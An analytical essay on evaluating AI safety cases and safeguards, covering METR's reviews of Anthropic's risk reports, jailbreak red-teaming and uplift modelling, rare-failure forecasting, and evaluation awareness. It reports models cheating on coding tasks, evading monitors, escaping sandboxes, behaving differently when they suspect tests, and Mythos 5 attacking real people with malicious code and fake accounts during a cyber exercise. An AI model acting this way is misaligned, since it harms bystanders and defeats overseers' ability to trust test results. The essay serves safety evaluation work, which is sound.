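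| 4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Yes |

To support Claim 1, Anthropic argued that earlier models had shown no warning signs in wide use, and that its training tasks were too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. It had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each training environment from 0 to 100 for such incentives, and none scored above 18, leaving aside a few where the rating failed to run. METR replied that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, but that bad goals could also come from earlier stages.

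Claim 2 was the easiest to support because it only reports what the assessment found. Whether finding nothing is reassuring depends on Claim 3.

METR doubted Claim 3 for two reasons. Opus 4.6 might recognise the test scenarios as artificial (evaluation awareness), and METR knew of bad behaviour that the assessment had not caught. On one set of long software tasks, for example, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. Cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting against the developer, but it suggests that the assessment could miss other bad behaviour.

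For Claim 4, METR wanted stronger tests of what the model could do without writing down its reasoning. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor under those conditions. METR also criticised Anthropic's use of a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

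### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It defines a "significant" issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. It did not use its stronger label, "critical", which is for issues that would overturn that conclusion.

These verdicts can be consistent because the four claims do not all depend on one another. Claims 2 and 3 need each other, but Claim 1 is separate evidence that the model has no dangerous goals, and Claim 4 is a reason to expect safeguards to work if the model does have them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claim 1 leaves a 10% chance of dangerous goals, and that the assessment would detect them 90% of the time. If the assessment finds none, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If safeguards remove 90% of the remaining risk, 0.11% is left. If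 the assessment would detect such goals only half the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.3%, and the same safeguards reduce the risk to 0.53%. This serious weakness in Claim 3 makes the final risk about five times higher, but someone could still reasonably call it low.

That calculation assumes that the safeguards work equally well whether or not a model can deceive its testers, which is probably false. If they stopped only half of the danger from a model that can, the final figure would be about 2.6%, more than twenty times the original 0.11%. METR found a similar dependence in Anthropic's treatment of the pathways. Anthropic's arguments about sandbagging, data poisoning and government decisions all relied on the alignment assessment, so doubt about that assessment weakened all three.

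METR accepted the conclusion despite finding the argument for it weak, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. This record is good evidence against a model that causes trouble often, but much weaker evidence against one whose misbehavior would take longer to appear. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model might act only in ways that stay unnoticed for months, though it thought this very unlikely without earlier warning signs. The record also covered only incidents people had noticed, and Anthropic had not yet discovered the January break-in.

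METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much of the risk any particular technique removed. Residual risk can be low because protections work or because there was little risk to begin with. If protections remove 1 of 2 units of risk, the remaining risk is low but coverage is only 50%, which matters once a more capable model raises the total risk.

Anthropic revised its argument after seeing METR's comments. In a second review, based on a version from 3 March, METR found the reasoning for Claim 1 sufficient and agreed with the claim, which left significant issues in two of the four claims. Anthropic could justify more after the revision, even though the model had not changed in those three weeks.

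### When the evidence falls short

In May, METR published a harsher assessment of a different argument, from the section on automated research in Anthropic's general Risk Report from February. That section covers the danger that AI takes over scientific work and speeds it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 was very low, relying mainly on the survey of 16 staff.

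METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability the survey offered for the key question was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not establish that the risk was very low. The result was also not quite unanimous, because one of the employees Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question. In addition, Anthropic had argued only that the model couldn't automate research completely. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the direction.

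METR again agreed with the conclusion, but this time it said that on Anthropic's evidence alone it "would likely disagree". It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. In March METR thought that parts of the argument were weak, but by May it thought that the argument did not establish its conclusion. Both reviews have "Agree" beside the main conclusion, so a reader who checks only that column would miss this change.

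Outside evidence of this kind may not be available for the next model, particularly if the developer uses that model internally before releasing it. By November METR was also less reassured. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

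METR had far more access for that review, but readers could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general approach of showing outside evaluators safety information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, and letting them publish reasoned conclusions. This is better than asking the public to trust the developer alone, but sceptical readers can't follow the argument down to the evidence, which is part of what makes a safety case valuable.

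### Is testing the finished model enough?

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, specialists in safety engineering make a more basic complaint, that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release. The paper gives the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not just because they passed tests.

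Anthropic's argument only partly fits this description, since Claim 1 is about how the company trains its models. Buhl and colleagues also allow for safety cases that begin before development and change over a system's lifetime. A harder problem with the comparison is that aircraft engineers can often calculate how a design decision will affect a wing's strength, while AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how a change in training will affect a model's goals. They have to rely on testing the result. Starting the safety case earlier would record their decisions and might stop some bad ones, but it would not give them a way to calculate those effects.

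The paper is more persuasive about what counts as safe enough. British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. By that standard, showing that a risk is very low is not enough. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%, and a regulator applying the British rule would ask why Anthropic hadn't already done so.

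### A number for the unknown

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay, examined the policies that five AI companies had published for managing severe risks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. None of the policies specified how much residual risk the company would accept, or provided a way to estimate the risk from unforeseen threats. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk, but left highly persuasive AI out of its policy because the company did not yet understand it well enough.

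Collman and colleagues also warn that covering 99% of the ways to attack a system can mean successfully defending it only 1% of the time. This is right when an intelligent opponent can search for the gap, but much too pessimistic about accidents, because no one is looking for the gap.

The usual objection to their demand for numbers is that the numbers would be made up. Barrett and colleagues partly agree, since they found it difficult to get credible probabilities even for a small part of one safety case. But they also found that trying improves the argument by showing which doubts matter most. Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection and, like *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue for giving a number even if it is a guess. This seems right. Anyone can compare "<50%" with "very low", which is how METR could show that Anthropic's survey was inadequate. Anthropic's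 four claims about Opus 4.6 contain no numbers, so it is difficult to say how wrong any of them would have to be to change the conclusion.

### The Nimrod lesson

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and it failed to deal with the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. The project's independent adviser had not read the manufacturer's reports.

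The Nimrod's thirty-year safe record was much longer than the few weeks of use that supported METR's confidence in Opus 4.6. METR was more careful than the Nimrod team, since it said how much it relied on those few weeks and listed the weaknesses in the rest of the argument. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. But Anthropic could veto publication of the review. METR reports that Anthropic made only one redaction, which led METR to reword a minor point, and that in future it wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

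*Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses a criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who worries that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. He would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Defenders such as Buhl and colleagues answer that developers judge safety anyway, and that writing the argument down lets other people find the mistakes. METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 are a good example. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. But practitioners aren't neutral judges of their own methods, and accidents are so rare that any effect would be hard to measure.

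Haddon-Cave suggested renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for dangers. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea, and a new name would not have made people read the reports. METR made more practical recommendations to Anthropic. It asked the company to state in advance which tasks Opus 4.6 should be unable to do, so that its claim could be tested and disproved. It also suggested reserving some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model, because a model can learn to pass familiar tests without becoming safer.

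## What can red-teaming say about the harm that still gets through?

A red team is a group of people or AI systems that a developer asks to defeat a protection, to find its weaknesses before anyone exploits them. If 95% of a red team's attacks on the example company's hacking filter fail, it doesn't follow that 5% of the hacking risk remains.

Attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

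The figure also depends on which attempts the team happened to make. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid people to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The researchers then tried a sample of those people's prompts on a model with no safety training, and only about 16% succeeded. The testers had probably altered their questions so much to get past Anthropic's filters that even a full answer no longer contained the harmful details.

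A version of Claude with ordinary safety training let through about 14% of those prompts. A slightly later version let through 86% of a different set, from which Sharma and colleagues had removed any prompt that didn't work on an unprotected model. They also graded the two sets differently. Because of these differences, the two rates don't show that Claude had become six times less safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates have the same problem and can't support conclusions about which system is safer.

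Even a perfectly measured attack success rate would leave out how many people will attack, how long they will keep trying, how much harm they would do, and whether they could have done it without AI.

### From effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a method for including those facts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces it as a way for developers to set thresholds for deciding whether to release a model. The attackers in the example are novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice makes an attempt by spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through one pathway.

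Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the help such a person would need. Each red teamer tries to get the protected model to fulfil them, in any order. The developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The results give a safeguard evasion curve for each red teamer, which plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards. Two filters that both stop 95% of prompts can have very different curves if red teamers find a lasting way round one in an afternoon but can't get past the other for months.

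The developer tests some protections separately. If it banned testers every time they triggered an alarm, they would spend most of their time opening new accounts and find few weaknesses in the filters. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the testers carry on, but tell them when they would have lost an account and add time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks for a new account. If a tester needs 12 days to fulfil the requests and would have lost four accounts, each taking two days to replace, the curve shows 20 days.

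The result is a cautious estimate only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them for succeeding, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. They would also continue testing after release, because jailbreaks spread online.

The developer then combines the curves, extends them beyond the period of the test, and enters the result into an uplift model. Uplift is the expected harm that the AI assistant adds, compared with a world where the developer hadn't released it. The model needs two more curves:

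- The willingness-to-pay distribution gives the share of attackers who will invest each amount of time. The "payment" is in time, not money.
- The time-cost curve gives an attacker's chance of success after each amount of time. It has one version for attackers with no assistant, one for an unprotected assistant and one for a protected assistant.

In each of those three situations:

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success over the time attackers will invest

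The risk is R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm per success, p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if someone spends time t on it, and f(t) is the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The red team's results enter through the protected curve. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so:

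p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

An attacker who loses 15 days to the safeguards has the same chance of success after 35 days as they would have had after 20 days with the unprotected AI. In this model, safeguards slow attackers down and lead some to give up, but they never make harm impossible.

Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This is presumably a slip, since they define a separate no-assistant curve and the calculation requires it.

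### Ten attempts a year

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year. The numbers below are invented, and the last three columns give the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | No AI | Unprotected model | Model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 60% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 60 days | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 1% | 10% | 6% |

With no AI, the expected number of successes is 10 × (0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.013 a year. The same calculation gives 0.172 with the unprotected model and 0.075 with safeguards. So the unprotected model adds 0.159 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.062. The safeguards prevent 61% of the added successes. If every success does the same harm, 61% is also their coverage of this pathway.

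The misprinted formula would have given a baseline of 0.172 instead of 0.013. Releasing the protected assistant would then appear to prevent about 0.1 successes a year.

The safeguards work much better against impatient attackers. They remove all of the added risk from people who stop after 20 days, 79% of it from those who stop after 60, and 44% from those who go on for 180. If the shares of these three groups were instead 30%, 30% and 40%, the same safeguards would cut added successes from 0.423 to 0.212 a year. That is a reduction of only 50%, and it leaves more than three times as much added risk as with the original shares.

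The red team's results are the same in both cases, but the attackers' patience differs. Clymer and colleagues would estimate that patience by surveying experts on the threat. Even if a developer spent millions on red-teaming, its estimate of the harm that still gets through could depend mostly on that survey.

### Six assumptions

The uplift model assumes that:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend the two weeks that count as an attempt.
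2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs.
5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected model.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false, but a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. This is fairly easy for the assumption about daily requests, because the developer can pick a high number.

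The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed matters more. If hearing that AI makes it easier draws in people who would never have tried, and attempts double to 20 a year, the protected model in the example leads to 0.15 successes. Subtracting the original 0.013 leaves 0.137 added successes, more than twice the earlier figure. The assumption about time could also hide a lot of harm, since an assistant might make each success more destructive as well as quicker to achieve.

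Independence is the most fragile of the six. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every harmful question in a field, can post it online. Everyone else then has something close to an unprotected model, and the added risk in the example rises from 0.062 back towards 0.159.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this kind of collapse. With their example settings, risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still have a lot to do after the jailbreak appears. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act in time. For harms that take only days, as some kinds of hacking might, a month would be too slow and the two-week minimum would be wrong too. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

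They call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and see how the result changes.

### When the red team finds nothing

A clean test result is also limited evidence. If a developer tests n inputs drawn at random from real use and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure.

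So 1,000 clean trials rule out failure rates above 0.3%, and a million rule out rates above three in a million. If people use a model ten million times a year, a failure rate of three in a million still means 30 failures a year. This may be tolerable for rude answers but not for catastrophes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of one million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. Ruling out failure rates above one in 10 million would take 30 million clean trials.

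The rule works only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. Ordinary users roughly meet this condition, but attackers search for inputs that work and then reuse them. Suppose a filter fails on one prompt in a million. A random test of 100,000 prompts will probably produce no failures, and the developer can correctly report a failure rate below 3 in 100,000. But an attacker who finds the bad prompt can keep using it, and the filter will fail every time. More random testing would improve the developer's estimate for ordinary users but wouldn't help against this attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes a related distinction between evidence gaps that more data can close and those it can't.

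Counting the red team's attempts as the n trials doesn't help, because red teamers don't choose inputs at random either. They look for failures, so they should find far more than ordinary users would, but they may find fewer than a richer or more patient attacker would. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable those failures are.

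### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Since 2025 several teams have tried to estimate rare failures from small tests. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses on every try in a test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, and a developer can use it to measure how close a prompt came to working.

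They found that the highest elicitation probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10⁶ tries, and the worst in 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 should work about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can predict a serious weakness from a test in which the model never misbehaved. (Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values, so one odd prompt can distort the forecast.)

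In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be. In 86% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but the forecast is still useful to a developer that would otherwise have reported "no failures". Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

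Measuring such small probabilities by brute force takes a very large number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and reduce the weight of each one by how much more likely the copy was than the original to produce it. An answer that is 1,000 times more likely from the copy counts as a thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

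Their results also show that a developer learns little from trying each prompt only once. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single try, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary rewording also changed the odds. For one request to another of the models, Phi-4, the most effective of 25 paraphrases raised the chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%, so a risk estimate based on the original wording alone would have been too low by a factor of about 200,000.

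An estimate therefore has to specify which prompts it covers. Eshra and colleagues do this by generating prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and estimating how often a model misbehaves on them. Their method can work with as few as 200 trials and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the estimates change substantially with the recipe, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use. The behaviours they tested were excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are far from catastrophic.

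Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a different model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

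These methods could greatly improve estimates of accidental misbehaviour and of attacks that resemble the ones in the test, but they don't remove the problem of attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only what happens as the number of prompts increases, and that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model.

### Anthropic's classifiers against the public

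Published defences have often done far worse against testers who adapt their attacks than they did in the papers that introduced them. A fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor substitute for people who can adapt to the defence. Anthropic has tested one family of safeguards with both fixed attacks and adaptive testers, and published the results.

Constitutional Classifiers are filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks that get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A novice would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question is much less dangerous than one that works on all of them.

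Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page that accompanied the paper, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% on 10,000 fixed prompts. It also gives the results of a week-long public challenge in February 2025. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor that evaluates each answer together with the question that led to it. The successor uses a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, to select exchanges for closer inspection.

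| Test with human attackers | Effort | Harmful questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 183 active people, about 4,720 hours | 10 | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | 8 | 4 passed every question, 1 with a universal jailbreak |
| Successor, 2026 | About 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | 8 | 1 high-risk weakness, no universal jailbreak |

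The prototype's clean record is less impressive than it looks because the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a safeguard that refused everything would have done even better. The number of hours is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. If we generously treat 4,720 hours as random trials, the 3/n rule excludes only discovery rates above about one universal jailbreak per 1,570 hours. The public challenge's one success in 3,700 hours is well within that limit, although the two tests used different versions of the classifiers.

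In the public challenge, it took five days for anyone to pass all eight questions. Anthropic points out that the conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real novice could learn only by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in real use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and repaired weaknesses. But the challenge lasted only a week, and real attackers can take as long as they like.

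Sharma and colleagues used a rough model, which they describe as illustrative, to connect the prototype's results to real harm. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the process had ten steps and partial answers were useless, the attacker would complete it 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). This assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely, but with a universal jailbreak it would.

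Cunningham and colleagues compare systems by high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to a system with the older design, and 1 in 198,000 queries to the new one. The rate appears to have fallen by almost three-quarters. However, if the new system were no better than the old, testers would still find one weakness or none about 12% of the time. An intermediate design had 5 weaknesses in 569,000 queries, and the new system's advantage over that one could easily be due to chance. The reduction in computing is much clearer. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1%, down from 23.7% for the first generation. The new system also refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

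The tests' main weakness for an uplift model is that they were short. The 339 people in the public challenge spent about 11 hours each, and the prototype's testers spent about 26 hours each. Clymer and colleagues define an attempt as lasting more than two weeks. Skilled testers get further in an hour than novices do, but the developer still has to extrapolate most of the evasion curve.

Tests of the intermediate design give some evidence about the rest of that curve. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in their 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the paid testers alone would probably have overestimated how well the system held up against persistent attackers. In the example with ten attempts a year, the most persistent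 tenth of attackers account for about 80% of the added risk that remains despite the safeguards.

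## Does a technique cover as much in real use as in tests?

Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons held up well against paid testers, who spent thousands of hours trying to bypass them. But for eleven months, the classifiers weren't running on the platforms that about 50,000 other people used.

A test score may also overstate a technique's coverage because the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, or because good behaviour it learned in one kind of work does not carry over to another.

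### Eleven months without a filter

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers stayed off until April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Contractors generated about 133 million exchanges without them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

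The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers had no flagged conversations to look at. They couldn't tell whether the filter wasn't running or nobody was misusing the platform.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and 62 from everyone else. Employees read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. They saw no clear cases of worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations touched on knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

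That is probably right, but the review was least thorough where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledges that a threat actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role could regularly ask about weapons without looking suspicious. By the 3/n rule, finding nothing in 30 random transcripts only rules out a misuse rate above about 10%, so around 35 of the 378 could have contained real misuse, and reading the rest would not have taken much work.

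The better a filter is, the more its coverage depends on whether it runs on all traffic. Suppose a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks and runs on 99% of traffic, but a fifth of the harm would come through the other 1%. It then covers 76% of the harm and leaves 24%. Improving the filter to stop 99% of the harmful requests it checks would cut the remaining harm to about 21%, while running the original filter on all traffic would cut it to 5%. A fifth may be too high for a gap that nobody advertised, although a contractor whose job was to ask harmful questions could have come across it during ordinary work.

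A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access had lasted several weeks by then.

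Anthropic's February report had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, and the company has now changed its rating for that period from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the correction applies to existing chemical and biological weapons, not new ones. The classifiers' test scores had not changed, and they had never measured where the classifiers ran. Anthropic also wrote, correctly, that the discovery makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely. If one safeguard was off for eleven months without anyone noticing, unchecked figures for reach deserve less trust too.

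### What a rate of 3.1% leaves open

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in controlled tests the model was less prone to escape from sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a sandbox Anthropic had weakened on purpose, the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, a 92% reduction if taken at face value.

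Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a different test on a pre-release version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

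Nobody has published the suspicion rate for the sandbox test in a form that would allow a proper calculation. But suppose, as an illustration, that it was also 96%. Then only 4% of runs were unsuspecting, and the overall rate is a weighted average:

3.1% = 0.04 × (rate in unsuspecting runs) + 0.96 × (rate in suspecting runs)

Many pairs of rates satisfy this equation.

| Rate in unsuspecting runs | Rate in suspecting runs | What it would mean |
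|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% | The model misbehaves only when it suspects a test |
| 3.1% | 3.1% | Suspicion makes no difference |
| 39% | 1.6% | Unsuspecting runs are as bad as Mythos 5's average |
| 77.5% | 0% | The model misbehaves only when it suspects nothing |

The headline figure of 3.1% is therefore compatible with any rate from 0 to about 77% in the runs that most resemble real use. The extremes are unlikely, and nothing in the published figures suggests that the bottom row is true. Publishing separate rates for runs where the model suspected a test and runs where it didn't would narrow the range a lot. But the model would be unsuspecting in only about 40 of 1,000 runs, and a clean record in 40 runs rules out only rates above 7.5%.

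A model can also consider that something might be a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's audits. An investigator uses interpretability tools to examine what the model was computing, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

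If the 43% figure also held for the sandbox test, awareness would have left 57% of the runs unaffected, and the misbehaviour rate in those could be at most 5.4% (3.1 ÷ 57). That is far more comforting than 77%. However, the unaffected runs might be the ones with little temptation, since a scenario full of conveniently exposed passwords looks more like a test. In the worst case, the model would have misbehaved in every affected run if it hadn't suspected a test, and its true rate would be as high as 46%. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common evaluation awareness is but gives almost no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction.

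METR had raised the same doubt about Opus 4.6, and Anthropic argued in its August report that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies that it undermines them much more if the model is in fact dangerously misaligned. An aligned model has no reason to change its behaviour when it notices a test, so its awareness has little effect on the results, but a misaligned model does have a reason. If such a model behaves well whenever it is suspicious, and it is suspicious in 96% of runs, then 1,000 clean runs give the tester about as much evidence as 40 runs in which it suspects nothing.

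### Does suspicion improve behaviour?

All of this assumes that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. For Mythos 5, there is evidence that it didn't.

In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and that the cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

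The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

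The model may not have believed what it was told, since a tester could easily write such a sentence. Or the belief that the targets were simulated may never have caused the attacks, and the model produced it to justify something it was going to do anyway. The answers to direct questions favour the second explanation, although they may not reflect what the model was computing in the middle of a long task. If the second explanation is right, the test was a fair guide to real use for this model, because its beliefs about what was real made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar results in models from other developers.

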